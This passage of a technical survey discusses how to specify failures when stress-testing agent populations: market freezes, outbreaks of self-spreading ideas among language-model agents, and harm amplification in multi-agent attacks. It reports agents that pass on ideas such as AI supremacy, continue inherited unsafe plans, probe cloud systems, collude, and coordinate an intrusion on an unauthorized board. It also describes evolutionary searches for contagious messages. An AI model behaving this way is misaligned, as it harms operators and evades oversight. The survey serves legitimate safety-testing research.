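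A freeze requirement should therefore measure trade directly. But low volume alone isn't a failure, because people also stop trading when they have what they want. Suppose three buyers value an item at $12, $10 and $7, and three sellers would accept at least $5, $8 and $11. Matching the top two buyers with the two lowest-priced sellers creates gains of 12 + 10 − 5 − 8 = $9. If nobody trades, the entire $9 is lost. If every seller wanted at least $13, no trade would produce a gain, so the absence of trade wouldn't be a failure.

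An illustrative requirement, with time in days and both quantities as fractions of their normal levels, is:

always eventually[0,5] (volume ≥ 0.05 or unrealized gains ≤ 0.10)

From any day on, either some trade takes place within five days or little remains to be gained.

The formula detects a freeze but ranks freezes badly. Volume can't fall below zero, so its margin never drops below −0.05. With no trading and unrealized gains of 0.90, the two margins are −0.05 and −0.80, and "or" takes the larger, so the score is −0.05. A frozen market that loses nearly all its gains therefore scores the same as one that loses a fifth. For a search that continues past the first violation, total unrealized gains over the frozen days would be a better score.

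The gains from trade are easy to calculate if the tester assigns each agent a private value for the good, as economists do in laboratory markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic experiments of this kind with language models in place of people. The models' markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human markets, or not at all, and so allocated goods less efficiently. If the prompts describe the agents' preferences without assigning values, the tester has to estimate what each agent would have paid.

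*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports the closest case to a real freeze. Consumers buy from experts who know more about the consumers' needs than the consumers do. When agents running GPT-5.1 met only once, the experts often set prices at which consumers could expect to lose, and the market broke down. When they met repeatedly, the experts lowered their prices and consumers returned, but many of the experts cheated them. The repeated market would meet a requirement that the market not freeze, so a tester who cares about fraud has to specify fraud separately.

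Some halts are deliberate. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that blocks new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall. With 400 agents, it cut the average deepest fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Under a requirement that trade never stop for more than five minutes, this protection would count as a failure, so the window has to be longer than any permitted halt. In an hour with no shock, however, the rule halted a market of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average. At ten minutes each, that is 24 minutes without new orders. A 15-minute window might never detect this, so the specification should also limit total halted time.

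### Optimizers in market simulations

No published study seems to run an optimizer against a simulated trading market to find a crash or a freeze. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies destructive price wars between language-model firms, but it too sweeps across settings, with three runs for each. The study by You and colleagues used 1,200 randomized scenarios. The closest work is Trivedi and colleagues' search for bids that destroy welfare, along with reverse stress tests of interbank lending, such as Grigat and Caccioli's.

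Optimizers are common in market simulation, but they pursue goals other than market breakdown. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026), an adversary learns to choose market conditions that hurt one market maker, who can lose money even when the market works well for everyone else. The adversary also tended to settle on a few bad conditions, and training on randomly chosen conditions sometimes prepared the market maker better for new situations. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) trains a trader to maximize its own profit and tests whether it learns to manipulate prices. A similar search could find harmful agents for a falsifier to use, but profitable manipulation doesn't necessarily break the market.

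*Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses optimizers to make simulated prices resemble real ones. To save simulator runs, such methods can first search a faster approximation of the simulator, much as FReaK does with the car. A falsifier could use the same methods with a different objective, such as maximizing the highest daily severity instead of minimizing the distance from real prices. Calibrating the simulator first would also help, because the crash rate in Pham and colleagues' simulator depends strongly on the assumed behavior.

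*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) does optimize a market-wide outcome, but it searches for survival rather than breakdown. It models a market in which people compete with AI. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, looks for settings in which some of the people survive, and it penalizes settings in which the people disappear within the first 40 of 200 periods. The algorithm was meant to avoid trivial solutions, including total market collapse. Reversing its objective would turn it into a falsifier, but it could then quickly find those trivial collapses unless the tester restricted which settings it may change.

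## Contagion among language-model agents: specifying an outbreak

In *WolfSociety*, the spread of a rumor is one part of a score for market breakdown, but among language-model agents the spread itself can be the failure. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others harmful, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate people.

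The first setup is a team of six coding agents that share files and message one another. One agent starts with the idea and can only send messages. It can message everyone in one version, but only one teammate in the other. That teammate can message the rest, but the ideas rarely spread past it. Harmless ideas generally spread better than harmful ones.

The second setup is a chain of meetings, imitating a large network where agents meet briefly. Two agents talk for up to ten turns each. The system then erases the conversation, so the idea persists only if the new agent has saved it to its files. Each newly affected agent then meets agents that haven't encountered the idea. Following every branch would soon take too many runs, so Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents affected at the previous hop. The share of those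 meetings that produce a newly affected agent estimates the chance of transmission.

This study used an evolutionary search that kept the messages that spread best, whereas most of the agent studies described so far swept a fixed grid. The best messages for prompting a specific action spread at a nearly constant rate from hop to hop. The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the messages in the chain, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all transmission. In a search for messages that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, none of more than 150 got past the first hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

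### Who counts as affected

A falsifier can't count affected agents until someone defines "affected". In the team setup, a judge model read each agent's memory file at the end of the run and scored how clearly it advocated the idea from 0 to 3. Only agents whose files scored 3 counted as affected. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried having a judge read the whole run and questioning the agents afterwards, but both methods were noisier. With the memory-file method, an agent that wrote nothing counted as unaffected, even if it had adopted the idea. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing in one of the tests, apparently because it handled the memory tool poorly.

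The chain experiments show how much the definition of an outbreak matters. In one of them, an agent counted as affected if its files were likely to keep some version of the message spreading. A separate set of questions tested whether the agent still held the original belief. For some messages, the transmission rate stayed steady over ten hops while the belief faded. For example, a message about agents' dependence on American technology turned into one about their dependence on the operating system they ran on. Such a case would count as a dying outbreak under a requirement about the belief, but as a continuing one under a requirement about self-copying messages.

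### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of new agents that pick up a behavior from one affected agent. An outbreak can grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb for their chain: an idea transmitted with probability p at each meeting tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others.

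In their results, about 88% of affected agents had saved the message in a file that the system loads into the agent's instructions at every start, and these agents passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and passed it on in 17% of meetings. The weighted average is about 50%, so as a rough estimate, an affected agent would have to meet more than two unaffected ones for the outbreak to grow.

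Growth isn't guaranteed even then. Suppose each affected agent meets three others and each meeting transmits the idea with probability 0.5, for a reproduction number of 1.5. Let q be the chance that an outbreak started by one agent dies out. Each meeting either fails or starts a smaller outbreak that dies out with the same chance q, so

q = (0.5 + 0.5q)³

The relevant solution is about 0.24, so in a very large population, roughly a quarter of runs with identical settings would die out early and the rest would grow into large outbreaks.

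A tester can also easily get the reproduction number wrong by averaging over a whole run. That average is always less than 1 when a single agent starts the outbreak and no agent is affected twice. For example, if the outbreak eventually affects 60 agents, including the first, there were 59 transmissions, an average of 0.98 per agent. The estimate has to come from the early hops, or from meetings with fresh agents, as in the chain. The reproduction number may also change as the messages spread. Over 20 hops, some altered versions became more contagious than the originals.

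### Contact and adoption

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a September paper from a Tencent laboratory, split the reproduction number into two factors. Their model gives each agent session one of four states:

- susceptible, with a clean history
- exposed, having received an unsafe plan without acting on it
- infected, acting on the plan and able to pass it on
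- recovered, through its own correction or because someone isolated or reset it

For identical agents, the reproduction number is the number of sessions an infected session hands its state to before recovering, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. Four handoffs with a 30% chance of adoption give a reproduction number of 1.2, and halving either factor lowers it to 0.6.

The model treats the invention of the first unsafe plan separately from its spread. If a clean agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing an unsafe plan at each decision, a population has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 independent decisions. Making such inventions rarer delays outbreaks but doesn't change the reproduction number, which is the more dangerous property and which a falsifier that checked only for the first bad decision would miss.

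Wu and colleagues measured adoption in 20 scenarios. On ordinary tasks, the four main model setups carried out a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of runs. When the agents inherited an unsafe plan already under way and an instruction to continue, they did so in 40% to 95% of runs. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the agents received the same harmful request directly. The ordinary-task rates are uncertain because 0 failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%.

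Wu and colleagues also tested for contact by passing data over a shared network between two copies of a standard test environment that were supposed to be separate. No language model took part, so the probe shows that a path exists but not that agents would find it. They state that they did not demonstrate an autonomous outbreak over several hops. They supplied the unsafe plans themselves, each plan crossed a single handoff, and they did not measure how many sessions an infected agent would contact. The adoption rates therefore can't be converted into a reproduction number.

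The reproduction number, R, is a useful search objective because it would show steady progress well before outbreak size changed much. In Wu and colleagues' model, with identical agents and R below 1, one infected session leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, including itself. That is 2 infections at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so most of the growth comes just before the threshold at R = 1.

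### Shares, speed and seeds

The table compares several candidate objectives on four invented runs with 100 agents.

| Run | Agents seeded by the tester | Peak share | Final share | Steps until 10% affected | Average passed on by each seeded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief epidemic | 1 | 60% | 0% | 6 | 4 |
| Lasting foothold | 1 | 30% | 30% | 25 | 2 |
| Broadcast | 40 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
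| Dead end | 1 | 7% | 7% | never | 6 |

A search for the highest peak would select the brief epidemic. A search for the highest final share or the fastest rise would select the broadcast, in which nothing spread. A search for the most agents convinced per seeded agent would select the dead end, where one agent persuaded six others and none of them passed the idea on. The specification should still include speed, because of two outbreaks with the same reproduction number, one can take an hour and the other a month, and people have time to intervene only in the slower one.

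A real counterpart to the broadcast occurred on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined posts there through March 18, 2026, and found clusters that looked like spreading ideas, but one or a few accounts had written most of the posts in each. In the most prominent cluster, seven accounts posted at the same regular pace, and the other agents' posts died away soon after those seven stopped. They found no clear case of sustained spread between agents. Under a requirement that capped the number of posts, this activity would have counted as an outbreak. As with a retry storm, the better test is whether the activity continues after the outside cause stops.

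A high share can also come from a common cause. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research into an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board with roughly 1,200 participants, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents may have told one another about the board, but shared task inputs or independent discovery could also have led them there. A tester can settle such a question in a simulator by blocking the messages and rerunning the same tasks.

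None of these objectives measures harm. Because harmless ideas spread more easily, a search for the largest outbreak of any idea would probably return a harmless one, such as the devotion to whales. Harmful ideas also did not always lead to harmful acts. In the team tests of the AI supremacy idea with Gemini 3 Flash, agents escalated to a command that probed the surrounding cloud system in only 1 of 20 trials.

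### Harm amplification

One way to include harm in the score is to compare the harm among the attacked agents with the harm across the whole system. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven agents that handle financial requests. It runs each request twice, once normally and once with an attack. Each agent's harm is the difference between its behavior in the two runs, averaged over two AI scores and one rule-based score. Local harm is the total for the attacked agents, global harm is the total for all agents that took part, and harm amplification is global harm divided by local harm.

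The table gives their averages without any defense. Impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 for how badly the attacked run went.

| Attack | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several colluding agents | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared information | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or recurring attack | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

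A falsifier that maximized amplification would choose the attack with the lowest impact, partly because the ratio depends on how many agents are attacked. Attacking fewer agents makes the denominator smaller, and attacking all of them makes the ratio exactly 1, however bad the result. The ratio can also be large when the harm is trivial. A local harm of 0.01 that grows to 0.05 has an amplification of 5, while one of 0.8 that grows to 1.6 has an amplification of only 2.

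The amplification ratio can also mislead testers about defenses. In a scenario where one agent inflates a stock price, a filter called LlamaFirewall cut the attack's success rate from 44% to 30% and its impact from 0.05 to 0.04, but amplification rose from 3.4 to 4.4. Rahman and colleagues' own defense, IntegrityGuard, cut the success rate to 6% and amplification to 1.5, but global harm stayed at 0.55. Amplification fell because local harm more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.36, presumably because blocking an agent's output also counts as a change in its behavior. Amplification helps explain a counterexample after the search finds one, but global harm or impact is a safer search target.

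### Counting agents and following links

A requirement on the share of affected agents needs a formula for the group that contains a formula for a single agent. Xu and Julius (2016) define such a logic, CensusSTL, in *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* and use it to find patterns in data from a soccer match. The inner STL formula describes an individual's behavior, and the outer STL formula constrains the number of individuals that satisfy the inner one. Robustness for the outer formula follows the usual rules, with that number as the measured quantity.

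Take the requirement that no more than 20% of agents are ever affected for longer than 10 steps. For 100 agents, with a judge score of 3 as the inner condition, an illustrative version is:

always eventually[0,10] (affected agents ≤ 20)

Starting from any step, the count must return to 20 or below within 10 steps. Suppose the counts at steps 0 to 15 are 2, 5, 12, 24, 35, 48, 55, 52, 45, 40, 36, 33, 30, 27, 23 and 18. The lowest count in each window of 11 values determines that window's margin.

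| Window | Lowest count | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–10 | 2 | 18 |
| Steps 1–11 | 5 | 15 |
| Steps 2–12 | 12 | 8 |
| Steps 3–13 | 24 | −4 |
| Steps 4–14 | 23 | −3 |
| Steps 5–15 | 18 | 2 |

The robustness is the smallest of these margins, −4. The peak of 55 doesn't affect it, and a peak of 95 would give the same score.

The score from this formula can also change abruptly. If 90 agents are affected for ten steps and only one is affected the rest of the time, every window contains a step with a count of 1, and the score is 19, the same as if the outbreak had never happened. If the outbreak lasts one step longer, the score drops to −70. The average count in the worst window would guide the search better, since the extra step raises it only from about 82 to 90.

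Counting also discards information about each agent. If all 100 agents have a judge score of 2, the count is zero and the population seems as safe as possible. A tester could instead track the 21st-highest score, which reaches 3 exactly when more than 20 agents are affected.

A count does not show which agents are connected to each other. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds operators that count an agent's incoming links from, or outgoing links to, agents with a given property. Nested operators can follow links over several hops, and a formula can refer to several networks, such as one for messages and one for shared tasks.

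Suppose 100 agents work in five teams of 20, with links between all teammates, and 20 agents are affected, either all in one team or four in each. CensusSTL gives both cases the same count unless the tester writes a formula for each team. The first case violates a link-based rule that no agent may have more than five affected teammates, but the second satisfies it. It is unclear which case is worse, because the first outbreak has no unaffected teammates left to reach, while the second can still spread within every team.

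Links could also express a limit on transmission, such as "no agent ever passes the idea to more than one other". This requires a network of actual transmissions, because on a network of possible contacts the operator would also count neighbors that had picked up the idea from someone else. The monitors that Zhao and colleagues describe return true, false, or "undetermined" when an agent has too little information to decide. These are not graded scores, so a falsifier would also need a margin, such as five minus the largest number of affected teammates, which is −14 for the first case in the example and 1 for the second.

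### Outbreaks that happen by chance

Because agents' replies vary, the same disturbance can produce an outbreak in one run and nothing in the next, so a falsifier has to turn a batch of runs into one score. Suppose the requirement is that no more than 50% of agents are ever affected, and there are two invented batches of 100 runs. In batch A, 90 runs peak at 1% of agents affected and 10 peak at 90%. In batch B, every run peaks at 9.9%.

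| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean peak share | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Average robustness | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Runs that fail | 10% | 0% |
| Average robustness of passing runs | 49 | 40.1 |
| Average robustness of failing runs | −40 | none |

Neither the mean share nor the average robustness distinguishes a population with a one-in-ten chance of a near-total takeover from one that never comes close.

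Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, studied this problem in models where random events change the size of a population, such as the number of molecules in a cell. In one example, a chemical settles at either a high or a low level by chance. It must reach a level of at least 300 within 10 time units and stay there for 15. About 46% of runs meet this requirement. Robustness averages 170 in the passing runs and −240 in the failing runs, so the overall average of −53 describes neither group.

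They also warn that average robustness can be high when the probability of meeting the requirement is low. If 90 runs fail by 1 point and 10 pass by 100, the average robustness is 9.1, even though only 10% of runs pass. In practice, average robustness and the probability of passing often rise and fall together. When Bartocci and colleagues varied one of the reaction rates, the correlation between the two measures was 0.97.

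Testers usually care about the probability of failure, but it guides a search poorly when outbreaks are rare. A batch of 20 runs has a 12% chance of missing an outbreak that happens one time in ten, and for anything much rarer, almost every batch would score zero. Average robustness still varies across those batches. Bartocci and colleagues combined the two measures in a search for good settings, maximizing average robustness with a penalty whenever the probability of success fell below a limit. A falsifier could similarly minimize average robustness, then estimate the probability of failure for the worst settings it finds. Their searches took about 3,440 runs each, which requires little compute for a chemical model but a lot for a population of language models.

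Scoring each batch by its worst run would make rare outbreaks visible, but it also favors messages that spread by luck. The search in *Mind Viruses* had this problem because results varied so much that Papadopoulos and colleagues scored each message in the chain by the best of three attempts to cross two hops. If a mediocre message has a 30% chance of crossing each hop and the attempts are independent, it has about a 25% chance of crossing both hops at least once in three tries. A search through 100 such messages would find about 25 apparent successes.

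They therefore retested the leading messages over five hops, usually with 20 meetings per hop. This gives a much better estimate of the transmission rate, but survival over five hops is a weak test by itself. A message that succeeds in only 10% of meetings would still survive all five hops about half the time, because 20 meetings per hop usually produce at least one success.

### What a search could exploit in a judge model

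When a judge model supplies the score, a falsifier can lower it by causing an outbreak or by causing judge errors. Even a small error rate matters when few agents are affected. If 1% of agents are affected and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured share is about 6%. A requirement that the share stay below 5% would then fail even though the true share is 1%, and a search would favor whichever inputs produce the most judge errors.

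A judge could easily mistake agents that have rejected an idea for affected ones. In some chain runs, an agent with the warning persuaded an affected agent to give up the message. One of the persuaded agents wrote itself a note describing the message and how another agent had stopped it. A judge that looked only for mentions of the message would count that agent as affected. Papadopoulos and colleagues have their judge assess whether the files would lead the agent to spread the message, which should exclude such notes.

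A search can also go wrong in how it combines the judge's scores. In the team setup, the search used the average score of the five other agents, although only a score of 3 counted as affected. Five agents with a score of 2 average 2.0, while three with a score of 3 and two with a score of 0 average 1.8. The search would rank the first result higher, even though it has no affected agents and the second has three. Partial credit is useful early in a search as a measure of how close a result is to failure, but the final selection should use the definition of failure.

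Different scoring methods can also give different results for the same runs. In one of Rahman and colleagues' scenarios, an agent redirects money to the wrong account. Dividing global harm by local harm gives an amplification of 2.4 using one AI's scores, 3.3 using the other's and 5.5 using the rule-based scores.

Wu and colleagues identify harm from logged actions rather than by judging text. Their test environment records every attempted change in a log the agents can't alter, and a run counts as harmful only if the log shows the exact prohibited action. This method is much harder to fool than judging text, but it covers only actions that someone listed in advance. It also misses carriers, which are agents that pass on an unsafe plan without acting on it.

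Inaction can look like resistance in such a log. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash inherited only part of an unsafe plan, it carried out no prohibited action in 60 runs. It also never completed the safe alternative; 22 runs timed out and 38 ended with the task unresolved. A specification that also requires agents to finish the safe task would distinguish inaction from resistance.

A falsifier could use a judge's graded scores to guide the search, then rerun each apparent outbreak several times with a different judge. When the harm consists of recorded actions, it could also check the log. If the outbreak disappears under the second judge, the search has probably found a flaw in the first judge.

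## Failures that the specification leaves out

A falsifier can only report failures that its requirement covers. A search for outbreaks, for example, would not reveal that the agents had stopped doing their jobs. Usually nobody knows how many failures a specification misses, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Software testers can at least count some of the failures that a weak specification misses, by checking the same code against a strong one as well.

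### Weak and strong contracts for the same code

*What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison on EiffelBase, a library of lists, trees and other data structures that programmers in the Eiffel language had used for more than 20 years. Its code includes contracts, which are conditions that the computer can check while the program runs. A precondition must hold when a routine starts and a postcondition when it ends, while an invariant must hold throughout an object's life, except while a routine is changing the object. A testing tool can call routines at random and report a fault whenever a contract fails, so it can use contracts the way a falsifier uses requirements.

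One routine inserts a list into another at a marked position. Inserting "one" into "bart" with the marker on the r should produce "baronet". When the marker stood before the first letter, inserting "un" into "fold" gave "funold" instead of "unfold". This result passed the ordinary postcondition, which checked only that the new length was the sum of the old ones and that the marker had not moved. The strong postcondition specifies the whole resulting sequence, and random testing against it exposed the error.

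Polikarpova and colleagues rewrote the postconditions and invariants of 21 classes in this way without changing the code. They kept nearly all the preconditions, because those determine which tests are valid. They then tested each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes with each set of contracts, using the same random seeds for both. The sessions totaled 1,680 hours and nearly 87 million test cases.

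| Contracts that revealed the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| Both | 41 |
| Ordinary only | 7 |
| Strong only | 62 |

The library's developers confirmed 107 of these 110 faults. The ordinary contracts cannot detect any of the 62, so more testing would not have helped. The seven losses had little to do with the strength of the contracts. Four came from a few preconditions that Polikarpova and colleagues had tightened, two were hidden by earlier failures, and one disappeared because the code that checked a contract accidentally repaired the object.

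The strong contracts also located faults better. For example, one routine could put duplicates into a set, which should never contain any. The ordinary contracts detected the problem only later, when a different routine removed one copy and left the other. The ordinary contracts reported faults in the wrong place 12 times, compared with once for the strong contracts.

Testing also revealed 15 faults in the ordinary contracts themselves and none in the strong ones, though the comparison is not quite fair because Polikarpova and colleagues had already spent about a week testing and correcting the strong contracts. Still, a tester should expect some early counterexamples to reveal mistakes in the requirement rather than in the system.

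Writing the strong contracts took about a month of one person's time, in addition to that week. The ratio of specification to code rose from 0.20 to 0.46, and the extra checks did not significantly slow testing overall. With this effort, the project found about four defects per working day.

We shouldn't expect the same proportions in an agent population. Every operation on a list has one correct result, which a strong contract can specify in full, but nobody can write down the one correct state of a market after a shock. The 110 faults also exclude any that neither set of contracts could detect. The tests were random, whereas a falsifier is guided by its score and may therefore spend even less time on failures that the score doesn't measure.

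The strong contracts list what each routine may change and forbid it to change anything else. A tool expanded these short annotations into full checks, which revealed 11 of the faults. A similar technique could work for a population of agents. A tester could list the metrics that a disturbance should affect and require all others to stay within the range seen in undisturbed runs. For instance, a brief outage of a payment tool should delay trades but shouldn't change which agents win votes. This check can catch failures that nobody thought to describe, though it would raise some false alarms.

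### Collisions that teach an engineer nothing

A specification can also cover too much. If every collision counts as a failure, adaptive stress testing can return collisions that no driver could have avoided. It also tends to return the same type of collision repeatedly, as Corso, Du and colleagues found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). They changed the reward to address each problem.

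A changed reward excludes unavoidable collisions by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that determine who is responsible for a crash. Under these rules, the safe distance depends on the speeds, response times and braking abilities of those involved. Once the distance becomes unsafe, each party must respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. A collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen share of time steps. The share of time steps with improper responses also replaces the distance to the pedestrian as the miss distance. The printed formula subtracts this share, which would penalize the search for getting closer to a failure. The explanation implies the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.

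Corso and colleagues tested the rule on a car approaching a crosswalk with one pedestrian. They trained a search with each reward, sampled 1,000 runs from each search, and kept the collisions. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision, where, for example, the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car drove improperly in every collision, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, the car never stopped for a pedestrian in front of it because of sensor noise.

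To address the repeated collisions, the researchers added a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. The program measures how much two failures differ by dividing each path into the same number of segments, finding the center of each, and averaging the distances between matching centers. Two identical paths three meters apart would have a dissimilarity of 3. The test used two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures.

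| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

All three types already counted as failures under the original specification. The original search missed two of them because it kept returning to the most likely one. Even with the bonus, the pedestrian caused 15 of the 25 failures. Adding the responsibility rule would probably have removed most of these, but Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

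The responsibility rule would be risky in an agent population because it would discard failures in which no agent misbehaved. One such failure is the Amazon price spiral, where each bookseller's program followed an ordinary retail practice. Comparing the outcome with what the group could have achieved, as in the Cleanup game, would be safer.

When no one can write a good rule, people can label examples. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had people mark moments in simulated highway driving as dangerous or not, then trained a classifier to predict the labels. The search favored moments the classifier rated as dangerous. When the classifier was unsure, the search relied more on the distance to the car ahead. From one starting position, the median share of improper driving in the crashes, as measured by the responsibility rules,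 rose from 21% to 32%. The classifier was not trained on those rules, so they are a fairly independent check. Labeling would be harder for populations, because a person may be unable to recognize a dangerous moment in a market of 1,000 agents.

### An archive of football mistakes

Another approach is to collect many different bad runs, then work out what went wrong in each. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies this to TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. The paper's method, MADRID, looks for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly.

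MADRID keeps an archive with one slot for each combination of ball position and comparison player. There are 160 areas of the field and 51 comparison players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots), which makes 8,160 slots. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored starting position and its comparison player.
2. It moves the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. It runs the new position and estimates TiZero's regret, the amount by which the comparison player does better.
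4. It stores the new position if its slot is empty or holds one with lower regret.

A goal for the side under test counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. Suppose a bot scores against TiZero from some position. If TiZero playing against itself from the same position produces no goal, the regret is 1. If TiZero concedes against itself instead, the regret is 2. Because chance affects the play, MADRID averages four repetitions.

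A new position is compared only with others in the same slot, so a very bad position near one goal can't replace a moderately bad one at midfield. An ordinary falsifier keeps whatever scores worst, which is why the driving search ended up with 25 versions of one failure.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the worst of these positions. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, failed to tackle slow-running opponents, and shot from narrow angles instead of passing to better-placed teammates. The score measured only goals, not offside or passing. MADRID collected the mistakes using this broad score and an archive, and people named them afterwards.

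The search method also affected the results. Random starting positions gave an average regret slightly below zero, because TiZero usually outplayed the comparison players. Filling the archive with random positions instead of modifying stored ones gave much higher regret, but still less than MADRID.

For an agent population, the slots could, for example, combine the type of disturbance with the part of the population it hits. The comparison players are harder to replace. Samvelyan and colleagues had 48 earlier versions of TiZero, but someone testing a market would need other populations that can run under the same conditions. Zero regret might mean only that the alternatives were just as bad, a problem shared by the estimates of attainable welfare in the Cleanup game.

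### Variety or more failures

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) brought the archive idea to applications such as in-car assistants. Its tool describes each test by features such as topic, politeness and spelling mistakes, and a language model turns these features into a request. The search looks for requests that produce bad answers and differ from the failures already in its archive. It also regularly replaces tests that found no failure with tests very different from those in the archive.

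The table compares this tool with a search for failures alone and with random testing, each run for two hours. Coverage is the share of groups of similar failures that a method reached. The figures are averages over six models for harmful requests and three for navigation.

| Task | Search | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | failures only | 207 | 50% |
| Harmful requests | failures and variety | 120 | 58% |
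| Harmful requests | random | 77 | 65% |
| Navigation | failures only | 136 | 75% |
| Navigation | failures and variety | 91 | 86% |
| Navigation | random | 50 | 82% |

Searching only for failures found the most failures but had the lowest coverage. Rewarding variety raised coverage but found fewer failures. Across all five applications, its coverage was 78%, no higher than that of random testing. A tester who wants to know what kinds of failure exist could therefore start with random runs if failures are common enough to turn up by chance. Guided search is more useful when failures are rare, as they were in the football study.

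These applications use single assistants, not populations of agents. The failure counts also depend on a judge model, whose agreement with human labels was 0.79 on harmful requests and 0.71 on navigation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the counted failures are therefore probably judge errors.

Another way to get variety is to train a program that generates counterexamples. Peltomäki and Porres (2024) did this for single STL requirements, including some from the car transmission benchmark, in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*. Their generator's tests were typically as varied as random ones but had much lower robustness. However, Peltomäki and Porres measured variety in the inputs, and different inputs can cause the same failure. For example, a hundred different throttle patterns might all make the car exceed the same speed limit in the same gear.

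### Does novelty need a specification too?

A search for novelty still needs a specification, because someone has to define what counts as different. MADRID's archive uses ball position, so if TiZero makes two different mistakes with the ball in the same area and against the same comparison player, the archive keeps only the worse one. Sorokin and colleagues measure the distance between requests, so two requests with similar wording look like near-duplicates even if they lead to different bad answers.

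The choice of how to describe runs can also hide collective failures. Suppose an archive describes each market run by its final price and total volume. Two runs that match on both share a slot, and the archive discards one of them, even if losses were spread across all the agents in one run and fell on a single agent in the other.

*Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) makes this choice explicit. It presents a tool that sorts counterexamples into classes using conditions that the user writes. In a small example, an eavesdropper named Eve should never read a secret message, but she can if someone sends it unencrypted or if she has already broken the key. With suitable conditions, the tool separates these two causes, although there are infinitely many counterexamples. If the conditions mentioned only the sender, it would instead group the counterexamples by whether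 Alice or Bob sent the message. On a real security protocol, the tool reduced hundreds of thousands of counterexamples to a handful of known attacks.

A general-purpose model can supply the description instead. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025), a successor to this line of work, records a video of each run and uses an image model to convert the frames into a vector. Two runs count as different if their vectors point in different directions. The archive has no fixed slots. Once it is full, a new run replaces one of the two most similar stored runs if it is farther from every stored run than those two are from each other. This worked in a battle game and a wrestling game between simulated soft robots, with no hand-written description of behavior for either.

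Anne and colleagues also improve both sides in turn, so each generation of attackers faces defenders that have adapted to the previous one. In two of the games, this produced stronger strategies but less variety than improving one side alone. They note that the games still limit what the search can discover.

Video suits a battle because the important events are visible. A bank's debts would appear in a video only if someone had decided to draw them. Choosing what to show the model is therefore still part of the specification, though it is looser than a formula for failure.

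Anne and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Enhanced POET, which treats a new environment as novel if that environment changes the ranking of a fixed set of agents. The method therefore needs no description of behavior. Someone testing populations could keep several trading societies and apply each new shock to all of them. If previous shocks always hurt society A most and a new one hurts society C most, the new shock probably exposes a different weakness. This comparison needs only one score per society, but that score still has to reflect the damage.

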